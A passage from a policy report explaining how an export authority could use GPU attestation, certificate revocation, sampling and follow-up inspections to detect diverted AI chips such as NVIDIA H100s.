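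Downloaded lists don't reveal which chip the authority is checking, but they go out of date. Suppose the authority downloads the list at 06:00 every day and checks each of its 1,000 GPUs once a day, spread evenly over the 24 hours. At 07:00 on Monday, NVIDIA learns that someone has extracted the keys of 40 of these GPUs, revokes their certificates and immediately publishes a new list. The authority won't download the new list until 06:00 on Tuesday, 23 hours later. In that time it will check about 38 of the 40 GPUs (40 × 23/24), and whoever has the keys can pass every check.

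On Tuesday morning, the authority can search Monday's results for the 40 serial numbers and withdraw the 38 bad verdicts. The only lasting damage comes from what officers did because of those verdicts, such as releasing another shipment to the same customer on Monday afternoon. Officers should therefore download the list again just before any decision they can't reverse, and the extra download still doesn't identify a chip.

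The delay can be longer if NVIDIA also publishes on a schedule. In the worst case, the delay approaches

time between NVIDIA's lists + time between the authority's downloads.

If NVIDIA's revocation notices can be up to 24 hours out of date and the verifier downloads them every 24 hours, a revocation could take almost 48 hours to reach the verifier. Hourly downloads would cut that to about 25 hours, and any further improvement would have to come from NVIDIA. NVIDIA may take much longer than 48 hours to discover that a key has been stolen.

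A list of 100,000 revoked GPUs would be about four megabytes, at roughly 40 bytes per entry. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues that OCSP scales better than lists because its replies are small, but that matters much less to an authority than to a web browser making a quick connection. An authority should download lists wherever the manufacturer publishes them, and use scheduled live queries for the certificates that no list covers.

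The regulator should also archive the live replies and the certificates needed to check them. The signing certificate for NVIDIA's example reply expired on 31 October 2026, and an auditor rechecking the reply in 2030 would need a copy of that certificate.

### What AMD publishes

AMD publishes similar material for server processors that can encrypt the memory of virtual machines. These processors can be used in the same servers as NVIDIA's GPUs. GPU attestation doesn't check the host's driver, so an authority that wanted to verify the driver would need the processor's attestation too.

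AMD's service is simpler than NVIDIA's. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes three requests: one for a product's root and intermediate certificates, one for its revocation list, and one for an individual processor's certificate. The processor's certificate includes the security patch levels of its firmware, which the verifier compares with the levels in the evidence. The certificate therefore provides much of what the verifier would otherwise need from a reference value.

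To get an individual certificate, the authority must send AMD the processor's hardware ID, so AMD learns which processor it is interested in. But the certificate is valid for seven years, and the authority can fetch it when it grants the licence, long before any suspicion arises. AMD also lets customers fetch certificates for patch levels that it hasn't released yet, so that an update needn't wait for new ones. (The same specification lists an error for requests above the latest level, so a builder should test this first.)

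According to a second IETF page, AMD's service has no way to list what is available, so an outsider needs to know the product name or hardware ID in advance. AMD's revocation list also can't single out one processor, because it identifies certificates by serial number and AMD gives every processor's certificate the serial number zero. To block a single compromised processor, an authority would have to write its own rule rejecting that processor's hardware ID.

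### Getting the first root certificate

All these signatures depend on root certificates, and a root certificate can't prove its own origin. Governments already deal with this problem when they check electronic passports. A passport's chip contains data signed by the issuing country, and checking the signature requires that country's root certificate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets passport standards, requires countries to establish trust in each other's roots through a separate channel, but doesn't prescribe which.

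ICAO gives an example of a country that rates the roots it receives. A root is green if an official collected it by hand from a known person at a trusted diplomatic source, such as an embassy. It is also green if it can be verified using the previous root, or if it passes at least two cross-checks against other sources. A root is amber if it arrived by a known route but there is nothing to compare it against, and border officers get it with a warning. A root simply downloaded from a public website is red, and border officers generally don't get it.

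By that standard, an authority that took NVIDIA's roots from the company's web page and did nothing more would be relying on red-rated certificates. It could reach green in an afternoon or two:

1. A named member of NVIDIA's security staff hands over a printed hash of each root, in person, to two officials.
2. The officials compare the hashes with the roots on NVIDIA's website and with copies that a cloud company or another government obtained independently.
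3. They buy a few GPUs through ordinary retail channels and confirm that the chips' certificate chains lead to the same root.
4. They record what they did and store the roots offline.

When NVIDIA replaces a root certificate, it should sign the new one with the old one's key. The authority can then check the replacement without repeating the original verification, although it would still be wise to confirm the change by phone with a known contact.

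Countries also share the results of this work. ICAO publishes a signed Master List of root certificates for passports, which its members have sent through diplomatic channels. The edition of 24 September 2026 contains 597 certificates, but ICAO tells recipients to set their own policies for trusting the certificates. Export authorities could share a much shorter list, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips.

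Countries exchange passport certificates partly because each wants the others to accept its own citizens' passports. A chipmaker lacks this incentive because an export authority gives it no certificates in return, so a rule has to give it a reason to share its own. Even a careful handover shows only that the root certificate is NVIDIA's, and not whether NVIDIA was truthful about the values signed under it.

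### Draft publication duties

NVIDIA already provides much of what a regulator needs, but it can change the terms, format or contents at any time. A licence condition or rule could make the supply dependable.

The manufacturer is most likely to object to giving advance notice, since announcing an urgent security fix could alert attackers to the flaw. But a hash doesn't reveal how the fix works, and AMD says it typically tells customers about such updates before releasing them. The draft still makes an exception for emergencies. It also explicitly covers automated downloads, because free access doesn't always include them. ICAO, for instance, lets anyone download passport certificates by hand but reserves automated downloads for members.

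The periods below are starting points for negotiation.

1. *Completeness.* For every covered chip, the manufacturer shall publish all root and intermediate certificates, and signed reference values for every firmware and driver version it has released. It shall describe what each measurement covers. If a measurement has several legitimate values, it shall publish them all or explain how to recognise them.
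2. *Root certificates.* The manufacturer shall confirm the hash of each root to the authority in person, and shall sign each new root with the old one.
3. *Revocation.* The manufacturer shall publish downloadable revocation lists that cover both its chips and the signers of its reference values. It shall issue them at least daily, and within an hour of any revocation.
4. *Notice.* The manufacturer shall publish reference values 14 days before it ships new firmware, or at the moment of release for an urgent security fix. It shall give 90 days' notice of changes to file formats or access methods, and shall warn the authority before it starts any repair programme that alters measurements.
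5. *Archives.* The manufacturer shall keep every past reference value, certificate and revocation list available for 15 years, with the dates on which it published and withdrew each one.
6. *Bulk download.* The authority may download all of this material automatically, without an individual agreement, a fee or a query about a particular chip. It may keep copies and show them to courts and auditors.

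## Appraising one chip's evidence step by step

Once the authority has the manufacturer's files, its software can start appraising chips. This example uses an NVIDIA H100 because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs how that model attests. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results the company's own verifier produces, which makes it a good checklist for anyone writing a replacement.

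The H100 has to be in confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data moving in and out of the GPU. NVIDIA supports this kind of attestation only inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operator can't read. The mode reduces the GPU's speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% when running models on well-configured B200s, and 10–13% when training on eight of them. *EnclaveX* reports a much larger loss of throughput, 35–63%, for an H200 running a small model. An operator could turn the mode on only for checks, but the GPU must reset for the setting to take effect, so every surprise check would interrupt the chip's work.

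### The chip's two keys

NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent secret, the device identity key, into each H100's fuses during manufacturing. The chip uses this key to sign a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, and signs its reports with the attestation key.

The chip derives its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of some of its start-up firmware. If that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too and needs a new certificate. This limits the damage if a flawed version leaks its key, because the repaired version will have a different one and the authority can refuse the old certificate. However, anyone who extracted the fused secret itself could work out the attestation key for any firmware version.

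The two keys are part of a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | What it certifies | Signed by | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The chip's device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular chip | NVIDIA's provisioner | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | The model authority | The driver |
| Model | The authority for this chip model | The root | The driver |
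| Root | NVIDIA itself | Itself | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The export register should record the device identity certificate. If it recorded the attestation certificate instead, a routine firmware update could make a lawful chip appear unregistered.

### 1. Issue a nonce

The authority's verifier generates 32 random bytes, the length NVIDIA's software requires. It stores them with the time, the site, the chip it wants to check and a deadline for the reply. There are about 10^77 possible values, so an operator can't collect signed answers to all of them before selling the chip.

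A rejected nonce usually means the authority's own software generated one of the wrong length. A missed deadline is harder to interpret because the cause could be a slow network or an absent chip.

### 2. Receive the certificates and the report

Software on the host passes the nonce to the GPU and returns the certificates and the report. NVIDIA formats the report as a version 1.1 measurement response message from the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a measurement type, a size and a hash. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

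Sometimes the report doesn't arrive or the verifier can't parse it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists many ordinary causes, including a GPU that isn't in confidential-computing mode and a driver that isn't loaded properly. A missing report is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of smuggling.

This step rules out an empty server case with a serial-number sticker on it, but not a program that imitates a GPU, because anyone can write a message in the right format.

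### 3. Replace the supplied root certificate

The verifier swaps the root certificate from the driver for the authority's own copy, which exposes an imitation GPU with an invented root.

The authority's software should compare the two roots before discarding the supplied one. A difference could mean that someone has tampered with the driver, that the file is corrupt, or that NVIDIA has introduced a new root and the authority missed the announcement. If many sites send the same unfamiliar root on the same day, a new root is the most likely explanation.

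### 4. Check the chain and its revocation status

The verifier first counts the certificates. If there aren't five, NVIDIA recommends reinstalling the driver, which supplies three of the five, or trying another driver version. The verifier then checks the expiry dates and each signature up to the root. A broken signature means the chain is corrupt or somebody has assembled it from mismatched parts.

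The authority next checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the chip's certificates, using its downloaded lists or NVIDIA's live service. Revoking a device identity certificate affects one chip. Revoking a provisioner certificate affects every chip certified under it, and revoking a model certificate could affect every H100 in the country. If hundreds of chips suddenly fail this check, the authority should find out whether they share a revoked certificate before suspecting their operators.

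NVIDIA's software issues a warning when a certificate is on hold, which in the usual certificate standard means the issuer has suspended it but can reinstate it. A verifier that recognises only "good" and "revoked" would mishandle this case.

The certificate chain excludes imitation GPUs and other makers' chips, because neither has a key certified by NVIDIA. It may not exclude a cheaper NVIDIA chip with an H100 sticker, which might have a valid chain to the same root. The verifier should therefore check the model too. Copying the rule in NVIDIA's documentation would be a mistake, because it accepts only the Ampere and Hopper generations, and Asad and Grunseid describe the same kind of attestation report on Blackwell.

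### 5. Check the report's signature and nonce

The verifier takes the public attestation key from the attestation certificate and uses it to check the report's signature. It then compares the nonce in the report with the one it sent.

A bad signature could mean that someone edited the report, that it was corrupted in transit, that a bug in the device produced an invalid report, or that the report and certificates came from different chips. NVIDIA recommends fetching the report again, which quickly exposes a transmission error.

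If the signature is good but the nonce is wrong, a genuine chip signed the report, but for a different request. The operator may be replaying an old report, or the authority's software may have mixed up two replies, which can easily happen when it is checking 1,000 chips at once. Searching the stored nonces should show which happened. If the nonce belongs to another chip's check from the same minute, the fault is probably in the software's queue.

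### 6. Check the firmware identity

The chip's certificates and the report each contain an identifier for the firmware behind the attestation key. The verifier checks that the two identifiers match.

This check catches altered firmware that puts an approved version's identity in its reports. The chip derived the attestation key from the firmware it measured, so the certificate should still reveal the alteration.

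A mismatch here deserves more attention than most failures, because the likely causes are a bug or something more serious. An out-of-date certificate is unlikely to be the cause. If the measured firmware had changed, the old certificate would contain the wrong key, and the report would already have failed the signature check.

### 7. Load the matching reference values

The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and finds the manifest for each in its archive of NVIDIA's files. It checks the manifests' signatures against its own copy of their root certificate, then confirms that their versions match those in the report and that the two manifests don't both cover the same measurement record.

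The regulator should take the versions from the signed report. NVIDIA's tool also queries the host for the installed driver version and compares it with the one in the report. This is useful to a customer checking a rented machine, but for a regulator the host's answer is only an unverified claim by the operator.

If the authority's archive has no manifest for a firmware version, the archive may be out of date, or the operator may be running a version that NVIDIA doesn't support for attestation. The verifier should then record the firmware as unknown, not as altered. If a manifest's signature fails, the problem is in the authority's files or their source, not in the chip.

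The signature check on the manifests stops an attacker from altering a chip's firmware and then supplying a list of "expected" hashes to match.

### 8. Compare the measurement records

The verifier compares the report's records with the values in the two manifests. A manifest can allow several values for one record, so the verifier has to accept any of them. For each record that fails, it should store the record's number and the expected and actual values, because an investigator can't work from a "fail" result alone.

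This step catches a genuine chip running altered or unapproved firmware. But NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, in the edition that covers both versions of its software, lists incorrect settings as another possible cause of a failure. A mode meant for software developers can also cause one by changing the measurements. A pass doesn't cover the driver program on the host.

A verifier can also pass chips it hasn't fully checked. *EnclaveX* ran its speed test with an open-source verifier that didn't recognise all of the H200's measurements and was set to skip the unknown ones. That was fine for measuring speed, but in a regulator's verifier the same shortcut could let altered firmware through if the alteration affected only the skipped measurements. The verifier should report unrecognised measurements as unchecked.

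### 9. Match the chip to the export record

After the first eight steps, the verifier knows that the chip is a genuine H100 running known firmware. It must still establish that this is the particular H100 it expects. An operator who had sold 40 licensed chips could borrow 40 others of the same model, and all of them would pass those eight steps.

The verifier looks up the device identity certificate in the authority's register and checks that the licence covers this site. A match rules out borrowed chips. If the same identity appears at two sites within the same hour, someone may have copied the chip's key, or one site may be forwarding its nonces to the other.

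American export records don't yet support this lookup. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, and they show total shipments over time rather than what is at a site now. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though data centres approved under one special programme must keep them and report twice a year. Even a full inventory would normally list only the serial numbers on the stickers, so the authority also needs a table linking each serial number to a device identity certificate. The best time to make this table is before the chips leave the factory or the exporter's warehouse.

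An unlisted chip that passes every other check may be an unreported warranty replacement. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would replace four or five annually.

### A chip that fails one measurement

Suppose that the authority checks an H100 listed as chip 417 in its register. The chip, the site and the register are invented.

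| Step | Result for chip 417 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nonce sent at 14:00:00, with a deadline of 14:01:00 |
| 2 | Report and five certificates received at 14:00:03 |
| 3 | Supplied root identical to the authority's copy |
| 4 | All signatures good, nothing expired or revoked |
| 5 | Signature good, nonce correct |
| 6 | Firmware identities match |
| 7 | Driver 580.126.09 and VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01, both manifests on file |
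| 8 | Every record matches except record 9 |
| 9 | Chip registered to this site |

The verifier continues to step 9 even though step 8 failed, because an investigator will want to know whose chip it is. The expected hash for record 9 begins with 5e21, but the one in the report begins with b70c.

The steps that passed already rule out several causes of the mismatch. Nobody changed the hash on its way to the authority, or the signature check would have failed. The expected value isn't a forgery, because it comes from a manifest that NVIDIA signed. The chip therefore recorded a different value from the one NVIDIA published.

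The verifier then goes through the known innocent causes. One is the repair of faulty memory channels, but NVIDIA says drivers from 550.127.05 onwards handle this correctly, and chip 417 has a much later one. Another is developer mode, which the operator insists is off. NVIDIA's list of results includes a field for the GPU's debugging status, but the field is empty in this chip's report. An empty field doesn't mean "disabled", so the verifier can't yet rule out developer mode.

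The archive shows that chip 417 passed yesterday with the same driver and VBIOS, and with the expected value in record 9. Eleven other chips at the site also began failing today, all of them only on record 9 and with the same wrong hash. According to the operator's maintenance log, the machines containing these twelve chips rebooted at 02:10, and none of the machines containing the other 988 did.

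To test this, the authority asks the operator to shut chip 417's machine down completely and start it again. The verifier sends a new nonce, and the chip passes. The operator then does an ordinary reboot, and record 9 fails again with the hash beginning b70c, so the trigger is a reboot without a full shutdown.

A real case followed almost the same pattern. In early 2026 lripoll96, an H100 user on Google's cloud, described a GPU that passed every check shown except this one record (*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*). The record failed on 19 February after a reboot, passed on 1 March after a fresh start, and failed again the next day after another reboot. The wrong hash was the same both times, so the user suspected a repeatable fault rather than random corruption. The record's debugging field was also empty, which the user attributed to a known NVIDIA problem.

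The experiment on chip 417 makes a harmless fault likely, but doesn't prove one. Malicious firmware that loaded at every reboot and vanished at every shutdown would produce the same evidence, including the same wrong hash on all twelve chips. To tell the two apart, the authority would have to know what record 9 measures, but the manifests give the GPU's measurements generic numbered names. NVIDIA publishes a table explaining what the records cover for its ConnectX-8 network card. A similar table for the H100 would let an engineer see at once whether a reboot might plausibly change record 9, but without one the authority has to ask NVIDIA.

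### What the nonce proves about time

The authority can establish, using only its own clock, that chip 417 signed its first report between 14:00:00, when the verifier issued the nonce, and 14:00:03, when the report arrived.

The nonce doesn't show when the measurements were taken. RFC 9334's test for their age requires that time, but the H100's records contain only a type, a size and a hash, so the test won't work here. If record 9 dates from the 02:10 reboot, it was almost twelve hours old when the chip signed it.

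A timestamp on each record would solve this if the chip had a clock that the authority could trust, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments don't have one. They also describe a system that periodically sends the same new number to every device, so the verifier doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each. But a verifier with 1,000 chips can easily store 1,000 nonces, and separate nonces date each signature more precisely.

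A nonce also doesn't prove anything about what happens after the check. Someone could unplug chip 417 at 14:00:04. If the authority checks every chip at 14:00 each day, the operator has almost 24 hours with the chip before the next check. Random timing makes removing it riskier for the operator. If checks arrive independently at random, averaging one a day, the chance that at least one falls within a six-hour absence is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. Over ten such absences, the chance rises to about 92%.

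These odds apply only while the chip is offline. If it is running in another country, it may be able to answer every check.

### Why a valid report doesn't give the chip's location

The report doesn't state the chip's location, and the nonce reaches the chip through a computer that the operator controls. If the operator has moved chip 417 abroad, software at the licensed site can forward the nonce to it over the internet and return the signed report to the authority. All nine steps can still pass, because the report does come from chip 417. The detour might add a quarter of a second, which is well within the minute that the authority allows.

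A timed location check uses the same kind of signed reply but with a much stricter time limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a server at a known place that sends the chip a challenge, verifies the signature on the reply and converts the delay into a distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds puts the chip at most about 500 km away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply is poor evidence that it is far away. The signature prevents a different chip near the server from answering instead. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device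 only has to be able to attest reliably to its identity, though better physical protection for the key would make the result more trustworthy. Ordinary attestation is too slow for this check. In *EnclaveX*, checking a processor and an H200 together took 1.16 seconds on average, with everything on one machine. Subtracting the average wouldn't solve the problem, because the standard deviation of 0.03 seconds is equivalent to about 3,000 km. The chip needs a separate, much quicker signed reply, which Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to add with a firmware update.

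### What researchers could not inspect

The H100's attestation seems to work when tested from the outside. The security company Census Labs tested it together with Intel processors on Google's cloud, and the core procedures performed as expected. It is much harder to check what happens inside the chip.

NVIDIA keeps the firmware of the GPU's security processors closed, so researchers from IBM and Ohio State watched the messages going in and out, modified the public parts of NVIDIA's driver, and compared what they saw with the company's patents. This left some basic facts unsettled. In a talk, NVIDIA said the Foundation Security Processor performs attestation, while the patents give the job to another processor, SEC2. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, treats the difference as unimportant for security because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust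 anyway. The exact order in which the security processors start each other is also hidden inside the chip.

The researchers also scanned the registers through which a host computer can control the GPU. With confidential-computing mode on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't published explanations for all of them. The scan doesn't show that any of them is dangerous, but the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain why they need to stay exposed.

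The study found flaws, mostly in how the processor and the GPU exchange data. For example, some information about commands travels unencrypted. That matters to a customer with secrets to protect, but it doesn't let anyone forge an attestation report.

For an export authority, the biggest uncertainty is how secure the device identity key is. The study says only SEC2 can access the key, a claim that draws on NVIDIA's patents and that the researchers could not test from outside. They also excluded attackers who open the chip's package and probe the circuits, which a government with a few smuggled H100s might well try. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it unclear how well the H100's private key is secured. Anyone who extracted the key could forge a report that passes all nine steps.

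## Setting the pass and fail rules and following up failures

The nine checks give the authority a list of matches and mismatches for each chip, and someone has to decide in advance which mismatches matter. An outdated driver might worry a bank that rents the GPU but matter little to an export authority, so the two need separate appraisal policies.

The verifier's owner writes that policy and doesn't have to follow the manufacturer's suggestions. The authority can therefore be stricter than NVIDIA, for example by refusing a firmware version that NVIDIA still supports. It can also be more lenient. A cloud customer has good reason to reject a driver with a flaw that leaks customers' data, but the authority might accept that driver for a while because the flaw doesn't help anyone fake a chip's identity.

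The policy also has to state which company may vouch for which part of a machine. In a server with an AMD processor and NVIDIA GPUs, AMD's signature should count only for the processor. Thaler and colleagues warn against relying on the device's evidence to name the endorser, because the device would then determine who vouches for it.

The manufacturer still controls one kind of rule, the conditions under which its own statements apply. For example, it can state that a security certification covers only certain serial numbers with the firmware configured in a certain way. The authority decides how much weight to give such a statement.

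### Three ways to compare a value

Most rules in a policy use one of three comparisons. The examples here are invented.

- *In an allowed set.* The driver version must be one of the three that the authority has approved.
- *Not in a forbidden set.* The chip's device identity certificate must not be on the authority's list of stolen chips.
- *Within a range.* The security patch level of the server's AMD processor must be at least 12, the first level that fixes a serious flaw, and at most 15, the latest that AMD has announced.

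Firmware rules should use a set of allowed values, which blocks anything the authority hasn't seen before. A set of forbidden values would let through an attacker's altered version, which will probably be new to everyone. Ranges work only for values that have an order. Hashes have no order, so a rule such as "this version or later" has to use the version number.

Birkholz and colleagues also mention comparing two values within the same evidence. The verifier does this when it checks that the chip's certificates and its report identify the same firmware.

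### Why pass and fail are not enough

RFC 9334 allows a verifier to give a plain yes or no, and assumes that a device is non-compliant until a result shows otherwise. That works well for a company network, which can block a doubtful laptop until its owner fixes it. An export authority can't do the same, because the chip is already abroad. If it counts every unclear result as a fail, it will accuse operators because of gaps in its own files, but if it counts them as passes, operators will learn to produce unclear results.

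The authority needs at least three outcomes: pass, fail and undetermined. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting verdicts, uses four: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the verifier considers the device untrustworthy in some respect) and none. The last covers insufficient evidence, elements that the verifier can't evaluate, and a malfunction of the verifier itself. A warning can mean that the hardware is genuine but has known vulnerabilities, and an authority could treat that result as a pass with a deadline for fixing them.

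An export authority should store the reason for each undetermined verdict, because a chip that sent half a report is a different problem from a chip that nobody has checked. In the draft, Voit and colleagues advise relying parties to treat "insufficient evidence" exactly like the absence of any claim, which is a bad rule for an export authority because it ignores this difference.

An operator who expects to fail can also use the third outcome, undetermined, to avoid a fail verdict. Every undetermined verdict therefore needs a deadline and a party responsible for resolving it.

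### Six hard cases

The deadlines in this table are suggestions. An authority would adjust them after a few months of real results.

| Case | First verdict | Who has to resolve it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware with no reference value on file | Undetermined | The authority, then the manufacturer | 7 days |
| Old firmware with a known flaw | Pass, or undetermined if the flaw could expose the chip's keys | The operator, by updating | 30 days, or 7 if keys are at risk |
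| Revoked certificate | Fail if it belongs to this chip alone, undetermined if many chips share it | The authority, by inspecting the chip or asking the manufacturer | 14 days |
| Debug mode switched on | Fail | The operator, by restarting without it | 24 hours |
| Expired reference file | Undetermined | The authority | 3 days |
| No answer | Undetermined | The operator | 3 working days after a day of repeat challenges |

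Firmware the authority doesn't recognise is usually just new. The verifier should download the latest manifests and rerun the appraisal on the stored evidence, without disturbing the chip. Thaler and colleagues leave open whether an unreachable endorser delays an appraisal or makes it impossible. That depends on whether the missing statement remains available and still applies to the old evidence. An authority that keeps the evidence will usually face only a delay. If NVIDIA replies that it never released that firmware version, the verdict becomes a fail.

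Old firmware is harder because the discovery of a flaw doesn't change the firmware's hash. A chip that passed yesterday will send the same measurements today, but the manufacturer may no longer approve of them. Thaler and colleagues describe a manufacturer that signs a statement trusting a measurement, then finds a vulnerability and signs another distrusting it. Both signatures are valid, so the verifier needs to know which statement supersedes the other. Anyone who relays the manufacturer's files could hold back the second statement until the first expires. Downloading directly from the manufacturer removes the relay, and numbering the statements in sequence would expose a gap.

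The verdict should then depend on what the flaw allows. If it could expose the attestation key, even a report that passes every check no longer shows that the chip signed it, and the authority shouldn't wait 30 days for an update.

A revoked device identity certificate is a fail because somebody else may hold the chip's key. This isn't a finding against the operator, who may well still have the chip. But the chip can no longer prove its identity remotely, so someone has to inspect it in person. If many chips share the certificate, the regulator should send NVIDIA a single enquiry before arranging inspections.

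Debug mode can give its user access that normal operation blocks, so the authority shouldn't rely on what a chip in that mode reports about itself. Failing the chip is harsh, but the operator can easily fix the problem by switching debug mode off, restarting the chip and answering a new nonce. A site that writes low-level software could register a few chips for debugging in advance. If the debugging field is empty, as it was for chip 417, the result is undetermined.

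An expired reference file should never fail a chip, because the fault lies with the authority or the manufacturer. The CoRIM format has separate validity periods for a file's contents and its signature. If the contents have expired, the manufacturer may have changed its assessment of the firmware, and the authority needs the current file. If only the signature has expired, and the authority archived the file while the signature was valid, the hashes are as reliable as before. Software that follows the CoRIM draft would still reject the file, because it checks the signature's validity at the time of appraisal. The policy should make an explicit exception for these archived copies, or a whole fleet could lose its passes when a signature expires.

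A chip that stops responding might be broken, unplugged, in storage or in another country. Treating every missing response as a fail would penalise operators for power cuts, but ignoring missing responses would make unplugging a chip the easiest way to evade the checks. The pattern of missing responses can help the regulator distinguish between causes. If all 1,000 chips at a site stop responding at the same moment and return together an hour later, the likely cause is the network. If 60 stop responding a few at a time over a month while the rest of the site responds normally, the operator should have to explain why. Some losses are normal. At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators would replace about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000. They should have to report each replacement within a week to keep the register up to date.

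### False alarms in a large fleet

Suppose an authority has licensed 100,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them, and the checks flag 90% of the diverted ones. The other 20 pass, perhaps because someone is forwarding the nonces abroad. The total number of flags then depends mostly on how often the checks wrongly flag chips that are where they should be.

| False alarm rate | False flags | Real flags | Total | Share that are real |
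|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 998 | 180 | 1,178 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 180 | 280 | 64% |

Because the 1% false-flag rate applies to 99,800 lawful chips, investigators would find nothing wrong with more than five out of six flagged chips, and they might soon stop looking hard. Catching the last 20 diverted chips would raise the share of real flags only from 15% to 17%. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. If the number were 20 instead of 200, fewer than 2% of the flags would be real at the 1% rate.

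A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 100 false flags a year if it applies per chip per year, but about 100 a day if it applies per check and chips are checked daily. The authority should therefore open a case only when a failure persists. If a second challenge cleared 80% of the false alarms in the first row and none of the real ones, the total would fall from 1,178 to about 380, and nearly half would be real.

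Repeating the challenge won't clear a recurring fault, such as chip 417's mismatch after every reboot. But these faults tend to affect groups of chips. If 900 chips with the same driver fail on the same record, the authority can ask NVIDIA one question instead of opening 900 cases. It should group flags by cause and site before deciding how many investigators it needs.

### How many chips to challenge

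An authority may not want to challenge every chip every day, particularly if the operator has to reset an H100 to turn on confidential-computing mode. A random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *m* of a large fleet is missing, the probability that *n* random challenges all land on chips that are present is

(1 − *m*)^*n*.

If 2% of the chips are missing, the chance that 149 challenges include none of them is 0.98^149, or about 4.9%. The authority therefore has a 95% chance of challenging at least one missing chip. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so 149 challenges are enough for 10,000 chips or for a million. A small site needs slightly fewer, because each chip found present raises the share of missing chips among those not yet checked. For 1,000 chips with 20 missing, 138 challenges are enough.

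The missing share matters much more. If only 0.2% are missing, as in the fleet with 200 diverted chips, the authority needs about 1,500 challenges for the same confidence. It can spread these out by testing a new sample of 149 each month, which would have a 26% chance of including a missing chip in any one month and about a 97% chance over a year, as long as the chips stay missing.

These figures assume that the operator can't predict the sample and that a missing chip can't respond. They also don't account for chips that are present but fail to respond for innocent reasons. If 1% of the chips present are switched off, a sample of 149 will include one or two of them on average. A single chip that doesn't respond is a reason to ask the operator where it is, and the authority should be able to check the operator's answer.

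### The follow-up ladder

Avellar and Grunewald recommend layers of verification, with cheap remote checks running continuously and physical inspections for high-risk exports and anomalies. If a chip fails or its result is undetermined, the regulator could escalate through these layers, with a deadline for each step.

1. *Repeat challenge, within 24 hours.* The verifier sends new nonces at random times. If the chip passes, the verifier logs the fault and closes the case.
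2. *Notice and explanation, 3 working days.* The authority tells the operator which chip is in question, which check it failed and when, with the expected and actual values. The operator can send maintenance logs or repair receipts, ask for another test, or argue that the authority's records are wrong.
3. *Video walkthrough, within 7 days of the reply.* An auditor directs the site's staff to the rack over live video and sets them unpredictable tasks, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald warn that real-time deepfakes could replace the feed, so a video should close only low-risk cases.
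4. *Return request, 24–48 hours.* The operator ships the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. Officials can then attest the chip on their own machine, which rules out forwarding.
5. *Inspection, within 14 days.* Inspectors visit the site, unannounced if the licence allows it.

(Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests as random spot checks, but they would suit a single suspicious chip just as well.)

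If the operator misses a deadline, the authority escalates the case to the next step. It shouldn't treat the missed deadline as an admission of wrongdoing, and it should pause the deadline while the manufacturer's answer is pending. Meanwhile, the authority can hold further shipments to the same customer. It can lift a hold that turns out to delay a lawful customer, but it can't easily recover a second shipment from a smuggler.

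Letting an operator reply before an inspection removes the element of surprise. Three days' notice is fair to an operator with a faulty chip, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to stage a warehouse. If the evidence suggests deliberate diversion, such as responses from two sites under one chip identity, the authority should inspect before it hears the operator. It should always hear the operator before imposing a penalty. An operator who disputes the outcome can ask for the appraisal to be rerun on the stored evidence.

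The notice should also cover only the operator's own case. Birkholz and colleagues caution that knowing an appraisal policy can help an attacker, and an operator doesn't need the authority's thresholds or sampling schedule to explain one failed chip.

BIS can escalate only a few cases to inspection, because inspections take a lot of staff time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the work for BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

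### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

An inspection that relies on serial numbers can go badly wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the allegations prosecutors made public in March 2026 against a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants allegedly had many of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. For the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, they allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas.

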